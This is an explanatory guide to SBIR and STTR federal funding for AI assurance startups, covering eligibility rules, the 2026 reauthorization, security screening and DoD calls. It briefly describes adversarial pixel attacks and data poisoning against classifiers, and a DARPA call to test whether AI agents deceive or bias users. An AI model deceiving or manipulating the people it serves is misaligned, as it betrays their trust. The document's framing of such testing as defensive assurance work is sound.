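# SBIR and STTR awards as an entry route for AI assurance startups

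## What SBIR and STTR are, and what an AI assurance firm sells

United States federal agencies pay small companies to develop new technology through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) programs. Under SBIR, an agency reserves part of its outside research budget for small firms. STTR works the same way, except that the firm must carry out the project with a university or another nonprofit research institution. An award pays for a feasibility study or a prototype, and the government takes no shares in the company. Since 1982, the two programs have awarded more than $81 billion to over 34,000 small businesses, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026).

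Startups that work on AI assurance can apply too. AI assurance produces evidence on whether an AI system behaves as required. In the simplest case, the firm tests someone else's AI system rather than building its own, and sells either the findings or the testing tool.

### One product and its buyers

Suppose a military unit uses a classifier, a program that gives each image a label, to tell trucks from tanks in drone footage. Someone who can tamper with the footage may be able to change the label by altering the pixels too slightly for a human to notice. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that an attacker who controls the input can manipulate an AI system. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, gave that date in a 2025 call for proposals, whose text appears in OrangeSlices AI's *DARPA BAA*.

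An assurance firm could sell a tool that measures how much alteration the classifier withstands. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, and δ for the change that an attacker adds to the pixels. The robustness of the classifier on that image is the size of the smallest change that flips the label:

r(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }

The double bars stand for whatever measure of size the tester chooses. A common one is the largest change to any single pixel, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. If r(x) is 3, an attacker can flip the label by changing each pixel by at most 3 steps, but not if every pixel changes by less than 3.

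Nobody can try every possible change to the input of a large neural network, so the tool has to find upper and lower limits for r(x). For the upper limit, a search program changes the pixels in the direction that most reduces the classifier's confidence in its answer, and stops when the label flips. If that happens at size 5, r(x) is at most 5. If the search fails, the tester has learned little, because a better search might have succeeded. The lower limit comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that no change up to a given size can flip the label. If the proof covers every change of size 2 or less, r(x) is above 2.

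A buyer will want a figure for the whole system, so the firm repeats the test on many images at a fixed limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier labels 950 of 1,000 untouched images correctly. With changes of up to 8 steps allowed, the search flips the label on 340 of those 950. The verifier proves 540 safe and cannot determine whether the other 70 are. Accuracy under attack is therefore between 54% and 61%, compared with 95% on untouched images. The result covers only that kind of attack. A sticker on the vehicle, bad weather, or poisoned training data (examples an attacker has planted to teach the system something false) would each need a separate test.

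The classifier's developer could use the result to decide whether to retrain it before delivery. The organisation receiving it could use the result to reject the system, or to avoid using it where an enemy controls what the camera sees. Outside the military, a carmaker with camera-based braking or a hospital with software that reads scans faces a similar decision.

One buyer is the US Army, which in March 2026 was seeking AI assurance technology from industry to counter data poisoning and manipulated inputs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026). The Army has also paid for AI testing through SBIR, with a prototype award to Striveworks. The company offers its testing tools alone or as part of a larger platform that already supports an Army command-and-control program, according to Intelligence Community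 News' *U.S. Army awards Striveworks SBIR Phase II*. Striveworks argues that commanders will have hundreds of AI models available and will need to know which one to use for a given mission.

Assurance also includes scoring systems on set tasks, monitoring them in use, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. AI agents act over many steps, so testers have to assess a sequence of actions rather than a single label. One SBIR call in DARPA's *Active announcement topics*, "Influence Benchmarks for AI Systems", asked for a simulated marketplace for observing whether agents adapt, collaborate or deceive. DARPA wanted it because soldiers increasingly work with agents that rely on language models.

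That call closed on 21 October 2026. It was one of 29 SBIR topics that DARPA closed during the year, and the only one whose stated objective was to test how AI systems behave. Several others asked for new products that use AI, which is a different business from testing it. A 2026 executive order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence", and DARPA is changing its materials to match, so firms searching for calls may need to include that term.

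### Where the money comes from

Federal agencies fund SBIR and STTR from their extramural research and development budgets, which pay for work by companies, universities and other outsiders. Work by an agency's own staff does not count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025). An agency with an extramural budget above $100 million a year must set aside at least 3.2% of it for SBIR, and one with a budget above $1 billion must set aside a further 0.45% for STTR. An agency with $2 billion of extramural research would have to set aside at least $64 million for small firms through SBIR and another $9 million through STTR.

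Eleven agencies run SBIR programs. Six of them also run STTR programs: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services, NASA, and the National Science Foundation (NSF). In fiscal year 2022, which ended that September, agencies committed $4.4 billion to SBIR awards and $662 million to STTR awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

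The Department of Defense (DoD) is by far the largest source of awards. Agencies made 6,307 new awards worth $4.48 billion in fiscal 2023, according to *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. DoD made 3,161 of them, worth $2.32 billion. Health and Human Services came next with $1.35 billion, nearly all of it through the National Institutes of Health. NSF, which funds almost every field of technology, awarded $214 million.

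The Air Force issued more than half of DoD's awards that year. AFWERX runs the Air Force's programs and awarded more than 1,000 contracts worth $1.37 billion in fiscal 2025, according to *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization* from DVIDS, the military's media service.

DoD's budget request has no separate line for SBIR and STTR. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) explains that the department's comptroller transfers the money out of the research accounts. The amount therefore rises and falls with research spending, and the department has to spend it on small firms whether or not any office plans to buy what they make. The National Academies found that the two programs often run alongside the military's main technology work rather than as part of it.

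The sums are also small relative to the department's budget. The same review put the fiscal 2023 set-aside at nearly $2.9 billion, about 2% of DoD's research, development and testing budget and 0.3% of its total spending. GAO's figure is lower, at $2.32 billion, probably because GAO counted only new awards.

### Why the money is "non-dilutive", and what a contract asks for

Erick Page-Littleford, a director at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which oversees both programs, defines non-dilutive funding as capital that a business owner receives without giving up equity or ownership. A $2 million SBIR award does not change the founders' stake, whereas a venture capital investor who puts $2 million into a startup worth $8 million beforehand owns a fifth of it afterwards. According to the SBA, the government also takes no ownership of the firm's intellectual property.

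The firm owes work in exchange, and how closely the agency controls that work depends partly on whether the award is a contract or a grant. Federal agencies use contracts to buy things for their own use, and grants to support work that serves a wider public purpose. The Small Business Administration's *Participating Federal Agencies* lists DoD, NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Departments of Homeland Security, Transportation and Education as contract funders. NSF and the Departments of Energy, Agriculture and Commerce give grants, and Health and Human Services uses both.

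DoD lists its contract requirements on its website, which uses the department's other name, Department of War. The firm has to meet the technical milestones in the contract, file progress reports and submit invoices to get paid. It must go to the contracting officer, the official who handles the contract for the government, before departing from the agreed scope of work, even if someone directs it to make the change. This matters in AI because the field changes quickly. If a firm wins an award to test image classifiers and its customers want tests of language models halfway through, it cannot switch without first going to the contracting officer.

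DoD's rule is to accept the final report if the firm has completed the work, whatever the results. A firm should therefore still be paid if its robustness tool turns out to be too slow for large networks.

In one current call, by contrast, NSF offers up to $1.25 million for a prototype through a fixed-amount cooperative agreement. This resembles a grant, but NSF takes a larger part in the project, agrees the sum in advance, and does not later adjust it to the firm's actual costs.

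### The three phases

Both programs divide a project into phases. In Phase I, the firm tests whether its idea can work. For the robustness tool, that might mean running it on one small classifier and showing that the upper and lower limits are close enough to be useful. Phase II pays for a prototype, perhaps a version that a military test team can run on its own models. In Phase III, the firm sells the product or develops it further, with money from outside SBIR and STTR. The limits below are the Air Force's in late 2026, from AFWERX's *Get Funded*.

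| Phase | Purpose | Length | Who pays | Maximum award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Feasibility study | Up to 6 months | SBIR or STTR | $323,000 |
| II | Prototype | Up to 24 months | SBIR or STTR | $2.1 million |
| III | Sale or further development | No set limit | Other government budgets, private customers or investors | None set by the programs |

At those ceilings, Phase I brings in about $54,000 a month and Phase II $87,500, enough for a small team. Many awards are smaller. The Small Business Administration (SBA) gives DoD's usual range as $50,000 to $250,000 for Phase I and $800,000 to $1.83 million for Phase II, and the Department of Commerce pays only $100,000 and $400,000. Awards above the government-wide ceiling require an SBA waiver. Older guides often quote that ceiling as $314,363 for Phase I and $2,095,748 for Phase II, the October 2024 amounts, which the SBA's *About SBIR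 and STTR* still lists.

Most firms enter at Phase I. Some agencies offer a Direct to Phase II (D2P2) award, which lets a firm skip the Phase I feasibility study if it has already done equivalent work with other funding. Phase III carries no SBIR or STTR funding, but a firm that has completed the earlier work may receive a government contract without competing for it.

### Origins, the lapse of 2025–26 and the new law

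Congress created SBIR in 1982 to stimulate innovation, use small businesses for federal research, bring socially and economically disadvantaged people into technology, and get more federally funded research onto the market. The National Academies describe these aims as in tension with each other. Congress added STTR in 1992 to move ideas out of universities and federal laboratories by pairing those institutions with small firms. The set-asides have grown since fiscal 2010, when they were 2.5% for SBIR and 0.3% for STTR.

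Congress has always authorised the programs for limited periods, and the latest authorisation expired on 30 September 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization*, traces the deadlock over renewal to the Senate's small business committee. Its chair, Joni Ernst, insisted on reforms to keep out Chinese influence and favour "truly small businesses", while its senior Democrat, Ed Markey, wanted a one-year extension without changes as talks continued. During the lapse, firms with existing awards kept working, but agencies stopped issuing calls and making new awards.

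The lapse ended on 13 April 2026, when President Trump signed the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (Public Law 119-83). The act extends both programs until 30 September 2031 and leaves the 3.2% and 0.45% set-asides unchanged. Zhang reports that negotiators dropped Ernst's proposals to cap any one company's lifetime SBIR awards at $75 million and to cut STTR funding by 50%.

Congress now requires agencies to screen applicants more strictly for security risks and, from fiscal 2027, to limit how many proposals a firm can submit. It also created the Strategic Breakthrough award, worth up to $30 million to a firm that has already won a Phase II award and can match the money. Previously, only DoD, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Education could use D2P2. The Department of Energy and NASA can now use it too, and it covers STTR as well as SBIR. Agencies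 that could not spend their whole set-aside in the shortened fiscal year 2026 may use the remainder for awards in fiscal 2027.

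## Checking that the company can apply, and whether to bring in a university

A firm has to meet the eligibility rules for SBIR and STTR on the day it receives an award, which may be months after it applied. A startup that raises money while it waits should therefore check the ownership rules again before it signs with investors. Most of the rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *What size and eligibility standards are applicable to the SBIR and STTR programs?*

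### The eligibility tests

The applicant must be a for-profit business, so a charity cannot apply, but a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a social purpose in its charter) can. According to Cooley GO's *Nondilutive US Government Funding for Small Businesses Through SBIR Awards*, a law firm's guide for founders, the applicant must also have a place of business in the United States and either operate mainly there or contribute significantly to the American economy.

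The company can have at most 500 employees, including part-timers. Few startups come close to that limit. The National Academies found that half of the firms that applied to DoD's SBIR program in fiscal 2019–2023 had fewer than five employees. But employees of the company's affiliates count too. An affiliate is a business that can control the company, that the company can control, or that shares a controlling owner or manager with it, even if nobody uses that power. Anyone with more than half of the voting shares has the power to control a company, and the SBA may decide that someone with 40% has it too.

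If one customer provides 70% or more of an AI assurance firm's receipts, the SBA may presume that the two are affiliates, even if the firm has sold no shares. A red-teaming firm that works almost entirely for one big AI developer runs this risk. A firm in its first year runs the same risk if the developer's former senior staff founded it and the developer supplies it with contracts or funding. In both cases, the firm can rebut the finding with evidence that the two businesses are separate. Sharing a venture investor with other startups does not by itself make them affiliates.

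American citizens or permanent residents must directly own and control more than half of the company. Shares held by other small firms also count if citizens or permanent residents own most of those firms. Shares held by a founder on a work visa do not count, and the American subsidiary of a foreign company is ineligible.

The SBA calculates ownership as if everyone who could convert something into shares had already done so:

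eligible share = E / (N + C)

To qualify, eligible Americans must hold more than 50% of the company's shares, counted as if all convertible notes, warrants and options had already become shares. This includes options that the company has reserved but not yet granted. Startups often raise their first money through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares, so founders may own most of the company today and still fail this test.

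Some agencies also choose to open their SBIR programs to firms in which several venture capital, hedge or private equity funds together own more than half. No single fund can own more than half unless it is itself a small, American-owned business. STTR has no such exception. A startup that has sold 55% of itself to funds therefore needs to check each SBIR call for the agency's policy, and cannot use STTR.

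The principal investigator, who leads the research, must spend more than half of their working time at the firm during an SBIR project, according to a guide from the vendor SLED AI. This excludes a professor who wants to keep a full-time university post.

The firm also has to do the work in the United States. The Air Force requires firms to spend all SBIR money there unless it grants an exemption, according to AFWERX's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026). A company with engineers abroad can stay eligible if it pays for their work from other funds. AI firms that use overseas contractors to label data or write test prompts need to separate that work from the award.

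Finally, an SBIR firm can pass at most a third of the work to others in Phase I and half in Phase II. Even within those limits, the SBA may decide that the firm does not count as a small business if a large subcontractor does the central part of the work.

### When STTR is the better choice

A firm can work with a university under either program. In Phase I, SBIR allows outsiders to do up to 33% of the work, and STTR requires the research partner to do at least 30%, so a project in which the university does 30% to 33% of the work could fit both.

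| | SBIR | STTR |
|---|---|---|
| Research partner | Optional | Required |
| Firm's minimum share of the work | 67% in Phase I, 50% in Phase II | 40% |
| Research partner's share | Up to 33% in Phase I, 50% in Phase II | 30% to 60% |
| Who can lead the research | Someone who works mainly for the firm | A company employee or a university researcher |
| Majority ownership by several funds | At agencies that allow it | No |
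| Applications that DoD funded, fiscal 2019–2023 | 22.1% | 32.4% |

STTR is the better choice if a university group has to do more than a third of the feasibility study, or if the right person to lead it will not leave the university. This could easily happen in formal verification. Suppose a professor's group has spent years building a tool that proves classifiers robust, and only its members know how to extend the tool to larger networks. The firm could not do two-thirds of that work. If the firm's own engineers built the tool and only want a professor to check their proofs, SBIR is simpler.

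The table's higher funding rates for STTR are not a reliable guide to a newcomer's odds. First-time winners made up only 13.4% of DoD's STTR recipients in fiscal 2012–2023, compared with 71.1% at NSF, according to the National Academies. Nearly a third of DoD's Phase I STTR awards went to firms that had won at least 15 other Phase I awards in the previous five years. The National Academies saw a possible barrier to new firms, and suggested that academics at leading universities may be choosy about which companies they work with. Within DoD, the Air Force and DARPA had the highest shares of first-time winners, at about 17.5% each, compared with 7% at the Navy. DoD's funding rates have also fallen, to 23.3% of STTR applications and 15.4% of SBIR applications in fiscal 2023.

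The National Academies concluded that the required partnership is both STTR's main strength and a source of its problems. One problem is that the two partners must share the award. An Air Force open-topic STTR Phase I award pays up to $110,000 for three months. The university's minimum share would be $33,000, and a postdoctoral researcher on $90,000 a year would use up $22,500 of it before overheads. The company would spend $75,000 over the same three months on a machine learning engineer paid $300,000 a year, the top of the review's salary range.

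Another problem is access to data. More STTR projects may need to handle controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but unclassified government information. International students, who make up much of the talent in university AI groups, cannot see it. A robustness project could get around this by having the university develop the methods on public images while the firm runs the finished tool on military ones.

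A university's fame is a poor guide to choosing a partner. Purdue, Ohio State and North Carolina State led DoD's STTR program in funding, while the University of California, Berkeley was not among the leaders. The National Academies suggest that a university's experience with small companies may matter more than how much DoD research it does.

### What the partners have to agree

STTR partners must sign an agreement that covers intellectual property, confidential information and commercialisation plans. The National Academies warn that negotiating it can slow a project down, so the firm should begin talks before it writes the proposal.

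For a verification tool, the most important term in the agreement with the university is the firm's right to sell code the university has already written. The university will usually own that code, and a licence that covers only research would leave the firm with a prototype it cannot sell. If the code is open source, competitors may be able to use it too. The agreement should also state who owns improvements made during the project, and whether the firm keeps its licence if the professor moves elsewhere.

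The agreement with the university needs terms for publication, because academics want to publish and a paper on how to fool a particular classifier could help someone attack a system the customer still uses. The partners could set a period for the firm and its customer to review drafts, and decide which results stay confidential.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a licence from a university does not make the university an affiliate of the firm, as long as the firm can profit from its own work and bears the risk of loss. If a large university were an affiliate, its employees would put the firm over the 500-employee limit.

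### What a nonprofit AI safety organisation can do

A nonprofit cannot lead an SBIR or STTR project. It can be the research partner under STTR if it qualifies as a research institution, which does not require being a university, and it would then do between 30% and 60% of the work. Southwest Research Institute, an independent nonprofit in Texas, was the partner on 58 DoD awards worth $35.1 million in fiscal 2012–2023, according to the National Academies. A nonprofit that runs technical evaluations is more likely to qualify than one that mainly does policy advocacy. An advocacy nonprofit should ask the agency whether it qualifies before a company builds a proposal around it.

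Under SBIR, the nonprofit could still be a subcontractor. A company in which it held most of the shares could not apply, because only shares held by eligible individuals and small businesses count toward the ownership requirement, not those held by charities. A spin-off could apply if staff or other eligible Americans owned more than half of it and it had the people to do its own share of the research.

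### Security screening

Every applicant must disclose its foreign ties on a standard form, which AFWERX collects as Volume VII of the proposal. The form covers parents, subsidiaries and joint ventures in "countries of concern" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), and any venture capital or institutional investment. It also covers malign foreign talent recruitment programs, through which a foreign government pays researchers for activities such as transferring non-public information without permission.

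According to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), the questions also apply to "covered individuals", people who contribute substantially to the research and have been designated by the agency. The Air Force's list includes subcontractors and consultants. A part-time adviser with a visiting post at a Chinese university could therefore cause trouble for a firm with no other link to China.

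An agency must refuse a firm that has a parent or subsidiary in a country of concern. It must also refuse if an owner or covered individual belongs to a malign talent program or has an affiliation with a research institution in such a country. These grounds date from a 2022 law, which also required the agency to find that the link did harm, for example by creating a conflict of interest. In the 2026 act, the U.S. Congress removed that condition and added three more grounds:

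- a security risk that connects the firm to a company or person on any of eight federal lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List and DoD's list of Chinese military companies
- a security risk known mainly from a classified source
- any other security risk that the agency thinks warrants a refusal

Agencies must also look at investment, licensing and business relationships with anyone in a country of concern, and at the debts of the firm and its employees. Foreign investors are an obvious problem for AI startups, and even a small stake can be a problem if the investor is on a list. A paid contract to test a Chinese company's chatbot is a business relationship that the agency will want to know about. The rules are less clear if an assurance firm downloads a Chinese open-weight model to test it, because the download comes with a licence and the act does not specify whether a licence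 open to anyone counts as a licensing agreement. The firm would do well to record which models it used and why.

A refused firm may never learn the reason. Under the act, the agency gives notice "as appropriate", at its own discretion, and in a way that does not compromise national security. Crowell & Moring tell their clients that the agency must notify the firm in writing and explain its decision, which is a stronger duty than the text of the act contains. A refusal does not stop the firm from applying again in a later round.

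In January 2026, GAO reported that all 11 agencies used the standard form for the screening and concentrated their checks on proposals that reviewers had already rated well. Seven told applicants that disclosing a foreign tie does not automatically lead to refusal, but the Department of Homeland Security would not, because some disclosures can disqualify a firm. NSF had not published a list of who counts as a covered individual, so applicants there should ask.

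GAO followed this in November 2026 with figures from the Air Force, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health, NASA and NSF. In fiscal 2024 and 2025, these five agencies checked over 28,000 proposals and identified more than 1,700 possible foreign risks, or about one for every 16 proposals. One case involved a researcher who was a professor in China at the time, and another involved a company that had not disclosed a foreign business entity. The agencies also recorded over 11,000 other risks, such as weak cybersecurity or problems with patents. An agency that flags a risk can still make the award with conditions. But both years ended before the 2026 act, so the proportion of refusals may now be higher.

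### Registrations and cybersecurity

Before applying, the firm has to register with SAM.gov, the government's database of contractors, and with the SBA's company registry. SAM.gov registration is free but can take weeks, so it should come first. DoD proposals go through the Defense SBIR/STTR Innovation Portal, and other agencies have their own systems.

DoD also requires many firms to meet a level of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 1 consists of 15 basic safeguards, such as controlling who can log in, and the firm assesses itself. Level 2 has 110 requirements and applies to firms that handle CUI. Until 10 November 2026, SBIR and STTR calls required no more than a self-assessment for Level 2, according to AFWERX. Under DoD's published schedule, calls can require Level 2 certification by an outside assessor from that date.

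Each call states the required level, and AFWERX expects applicants to have reached it already. For an assurance firm, the level will probably depend on whose data it tests. A study on public images may need only Level 1, but testing a classifier on real drone footage could require Level 2 for the firm and any partner that handles the footage.

Firms can use award money for cybersecurity help and screening for foreign involvement, up to $6,500 per project in Phase I and $50,000 in Phase II, according to Wiley Rein's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026). Because this money comes from the award, it arrives too late to help with a firm's first application.

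### Three invented firms

Larkfield, which has eight employees and sells a tool that proves image classifiers robust, passes the eligibility checks. Its founders, a citizen and a permanent resident, would own 60% after all conversions. A university group wrote the underlying code, which Larkfield has a licence to sell. The group will do 45% of the Phase I work under a professor who is keeping their university post. That would exceed the SBIR limit of 33%, so Larkfield applies for STTR and will do the other 55% itself. One of the professor's doctoral students is a Chinese citizen whose only affiliation is with the American university. The student can take part because citizenship is not one of the foreign links that force a refusal and the project uses public images.

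**Quillon needs restructuring.** It does red teaming and has issued 7.8 million shares. Its American founder and American angel investors hold 5.2 million, or 67%. The other founder, a Canadian on a work visa, holds the rest. A venture fund's convertible notes would add 2 million shares, and the company has reserved 1.2 million for future employees. That makes the eligible share 5.2 million out of 11 million, or 47%, so Quillon fails the ownership test. It cannot use the exception for venture funds either, since its one fund would own only 18%. Cutting the reserve to 500,000 shares would raise the eligible share to 50.5%. If the Canadian founder became a permanent resident instead, the eligible share would be 71%.

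Quillon has two more problems. One large AI developer paid $800,000 of its $1 million in receipts last year, which is above the 70% threshold. If that income stays the same, Quillon needs about $143,000 more from other customers to get below the threshold, or evidence that the developer does not control it. Quillon also planned to give 40% of the Phase I work to contractors in Poland. It will have to do at least two-thirds of the work itself, hire any subcontractors in the United States, and keep the Polish team on jobs other customers pay for.

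**Marrow Bay cannot get an award.** It monitors AI systems in use, has 20 employees, and is mostly owned by its American founders, so it meets the size and ownership rules. But it has a subsidiary in Shenzhen that labels data, and an investor on DoD's list of Chinese military companies owns 8% of Marrow Bay's shares. The agency would have to refuse the application because of the subsidiary alone. A university partner would not help, because STTR applicants go through the same screening. Marrow Bay could close the subsidiary, buy out the investor and apply in a later round, though the agency could still refuse if it thought a risk remained.

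## Choosing an agency and a call for proposals

An eligible firm needs a call that fits its product. Agencies publish their calls as topics, which GAO divides into open topics and specific, or "conventional", ones. In an open topic, the agency names a broad field, and the firm proposes both the problem and the solution. In a specific topic, the agency defines the problem and firms propose solutions. A firm that measures the robustness of image classifiers could offer its tool under almost any open topic that covers AI, but it has to wait for an agency to publish a specific topic on testing classifiers.

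### Open and specific topics

In fiscal 2023, agencies made about half of their SBIR and STTR awards through open topics. Four agencies used only open topics, and four used none.

| Kind of topic | Agencies and their awards in fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|
| Open only | NSF (420), Agriculture (119), Commerce (62), Education (24) |
| Both | DoD (3,161, of which 41% open), Health and Human Services (1,392, 74% open), Energy (581, 12% open) |
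| Specific only | NASA (455), Homeland Security (37), Environmental Protection Agency (33), Transportation (23) |

Proposals to specific topics win awards more often than proposals to open topics. At DoD, 24% of proposals to specific topics led to an award, compared with 16% for open topics. The rates were 31% and 17% at the Department of Energy, and 28% and 19% at Health and Human Services. DoD published about 12 times as many specific topics as open ones, but the open topics received more proposals in total (8,281 against 7,742), or about 13 times as many per topic.

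The 24% rate is a poor estimate of a newcomer's chance of winning. Firms tend to answer a specific topic only when they already have something close to what the agency wants. The rates also combine Phase I with Phase II, where most applicants have already won an award. GAO found that first-time winners took a larger share of the awards from open topics than from specific ones at all three agencies that used both.

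Firms also compete differently under specific and open topics. An official at Homeland Security told GAO that a specific topic can bring in several solutions to one problem, and the agency picks the best. Under an open topic, a firm may be the only one proposing to solve its problem, but it has to persuade reviewers that the problem matters. Losing firms may learn more from a specific topic, because its reviewers are more likely to know the subject. One agency component gave no individual feedback on open-topic proposals.

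The labels "open" and "conventional" are only a rough guide to how broad a topic is. GAO scored nearly 1,000 topics for how narrowly they defined the need. At three agencies, more than a third of the calls labeled "conventional" were as broad as other agencies' open topics. A firm that searches only for open topics will miss some calls it could answer.

### The Air Force's open topic and its replacement

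AFWERX began experimenting with open topics in June 2018, according to the National Academies' *DOD's SBIR/STTR Processes* (2026). It wanted to attract new companies, get technology sooner and find commercial products that the military could adapt. By 2022, the Air Force credited open topics with bringing in more than 2,200 new companies. Research by Howell and colleagues also found that they attracted new firms to defence work. In 2022, Congress required every DoD component in the programs to publish at least one open topic a year.

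Smaller components told the National Academies that open topics brought in more proposals than they could review, many for technology they did not need. DARPA wanted "tailored" open topics instead. One it ran in 2026 was limited to medical products that work on both soldiers and military dogs.

The Air Force's open topics were much broader. DOD's *Phase I Call for Innovative Defense-Related Dual-Purpose Technologies/Solutions* (2025) covered almost any technology with both military and civilian uses, but the firm had to find someone in the Air Force who needed it. AFWERX's *Open Topic* describes a Phase I of three months and up to $75,000, during which the firm looked for a unit that would use the product and a program office that might buy it. The firm could compete for a Phase II award of up to $1.25 million over 21 months only after both the unit and the program office had signed a Customer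 Memorandum stating that they intended to work with it.

This suited companies whose product works on any AI system. HiddenLayer (2023), which sells security software for AI models, announced a $1.25 million Direct to Phase II contract from AFWERX to apply its existing platform to Air Force problems. Six months later, HiddenLayer (2024) announced a $1.8 million STTR Phase II contract with the University at Buffalo for research on attacks against AI. Both sums match the open topic's ceilings, so the awards probably came through that topic.

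In April 2026, AFWERX told applicants that it was replacing these calls with "focused" open topics. Firms still propose their own solutions, but the Air Force now names the capability gap the solution must fill. AFWERX also expected fewer open topics, fewer releases during 2026, and larger awards, with more of the money going to Phase II.

Specific topics already pay more than the old open topic did. AFWERX's *Specific Topic*, from June 2026, offers up to $200,000 for a six-month Phase I and $2 million for a two-year Phase II. The Air Force office that wrote the topic is the customer, so the firm does not have to find one.

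AFWERX says it has recently received about 10,000 to 12,000 proposals and made 1,200 to 1,800 awards a year, which implies a success rate of 10% to 18%. Its wording is ambiguous, and the proposal count may cover two years. The rate would then be 20% to 36%, but the lower range fits DoD's overall figures better. In fiscal 2025, AFWERX awarded only 1,049 contracts, or about one for every ten proposals if it received the usual number.

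### What the change means for a general-purpose product

An assurance firm's product may serve every AI system in the Air Force and belong to no weapon program. AFWERX now groups companies into cohorts around seven priorities, which its parent organisation, the Air Force Research Laboratory, lists:

- combat collaborative aircraft (drones that fly alongside crewed fighters)
- command, control, communications and battle management
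- contested logistics
- defence against drones
- manufacturing and readiness
- small drones
- weapons technology

AI assurance is not among them, although someone will have to test the AI in most of these systems.

The firm therefore has to pick one. Larkfield, the invented company that proves image classifiers robust, could offer to test the classifier that a counter-drone system uses to tell drones from birds. The method would stay the same, and only the images, the permitted changes and the report would be specific to drones. But Larkfield would need access to a counter-drone classifier or a realistic substitute, and someone in the counter-drone program would have to want the classifier tested. Larkfield would also have to rewrite its case for each new area.

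In return, the firm would start with a likely buyer. The National Academies found that open-topic proposals often match no existing military need, and so have no natural partner to take the product into use. Under the old open topic, a general-purpose firm could easily win a first award but then had to find a customer. Under the new model, it does more of that work before the award. This is probably worse for a firm that mainly wants money to develop its product, and better for one that wants to sell to the Air Force.

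Assurance has also become less visible in DoD's stated priorities. Calls from 2024 carry the label "Trusted AI and Autonomy", which was then one of the department's critical technology areas. The current list of six areas has "Applied Artificial Intelligence" instead. Some 2026 calls still carry the old label, so a firm should search for both labels.

### DoD's monthly calendar

DoD publishes new topics on the first Wednesday of each month. Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!* reports that Regina Sims, who directs DoD's SBIR and STTR office, explained the schedule at a conference in May 2026. At the time, 90 topics were open for proposals and another 43 were in pre-release, when firms can read a topic and question its author but cannot yet apply.

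The Air Force topics of June 2026 had a three-week pre-release and a four-week application period. DARPA's newest calls allow more time. Its November topics opened for proposals on 2 December and close on 6 January 2027, about nine weeks after they first appeared.

Pre-release is the best time to find out whether a general-purpose product fits a topic. AFWERX lets firms contact the topic author directly but recommends posting questions on DoD's portal. An assurance firm should ask which AI systems it would test, whether it would see the model itself or only its outputs, and which office would use the results. If the author cannot name one, the firm should be wary, because the main advantage of a specific topic is that it comes with a customer. Since October 2026, DoD has accepted only one proposal per firm on each topic, so a firm with two ideas should also ask which is closer to the need.

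In the topic number DPA26BZ06-DV026, the B stands for SBIR (an STTR topic has a T), and the D after the hyphen means that firms can apply for a Direct to Phase II award.

### Calls that asked for AI assurance

Few DoD calls are specifically for AI assurance. The five below, from 2024 to 2026, are examples rather than a full count, since agencies may list assurance work under cybersecurity, autonomy or the aircraft that needs it. Still, five in three years is few for a department that had 90 topics open at once in May 2026.

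| Call | Problem | What the firm delivers | Money | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, Securing AI/ML Models (closed February 2024) | Attackers can fool, poison or copy AI models | A prototype that finds weaknesses and defends against attacks | Direct to Phase II only, amount not stated in the topic | Air Force command and control |
| Army, xTechScalable AI (closed August 2024) | Machine learning systems are vulnerable to attack | Tools for testing, verification and continuous monitoring | A cash prize, then the chance of an SBIR award | Army AI developers and units |
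| Army, xTechScalable AI 2 (closed November 2024) | AI may fail in the field, and checking it by hand takes too long | Automated tools that measure risk and test data and models | $250,000 for Phase I or $2 million for Direct to Phase II | Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build a secure supply of AI models |
| Air Force, Runtime Assured Autonomy (2026) | Autonomous aircraft must cope when a mission goes wrong | Technology that keeps the autonomy within safe limits in flight | Probably $200,000 for Phase I, the usual limit for specific topics | Collaborative combat aircraft |
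| DARPA, Influence Benchmarks for AI Systems (closed October 2026) | AI agents may bias or deceive the people who use them | A simulated market for observing agents' behaviour | $1.8 million for Direct to Phase II | Government testers, and later AI companies |

In all five calls, the agency wanted technology rather than testing services billed by the hour. The Army rejects proposals for work that does not count as research and development, so a red-teaming firm would need to propose a new tool or method instead of its usual service.

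**The Air Force's 2024 call** suited firms that had already done the basic research, because applicants had to show earlier work, not funded by SBIR or STTR, on finding weaknesses in AI models and defending against attacks. HigherGov's *Securing AI/ML Models Against Adversarial Threats for Advanced Command and Control* reproduces the topic. The Air Force also wanted to know how much computing power each defence would use, which matters for a system that has to respond quickly. Export controls covered the technology, so the Air Force could restrict the work of a firm's foreign staff.

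**The Army's two calls** come closest to what a general-purpose assurance firm sells. In the first, the Army gave priority to testing and evaluation, verification, continuous monitoring, and greater transparency of code and data, according to the contract-search service Sweetspot. The U.S. Army's *xTechScalable AI 2 Component-Specific Proposal Instructions* (2024) describes the second, which had three parts, two of them about assurance. In one of those two, the Army sought automated tools that score the risk of an AI model, including a "black box" model whose workings the tester cannot see. The tools had to handle images, text, radar and radio data, and record how a model's risks change after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task).

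The other assurance part covered testing at each stage of building a model. The Army wanted to know whether its training data still matched current conditions, whether people had labelled the data correctly, and whether a finished model could handle noisy inputs without leaking sensitive information. It knew of commercial and open-source tools for AI risk but wanted versions adapted to military use that many units could share. The third part, on grouping enemy vehicles on a map, was unrelated to assurance.

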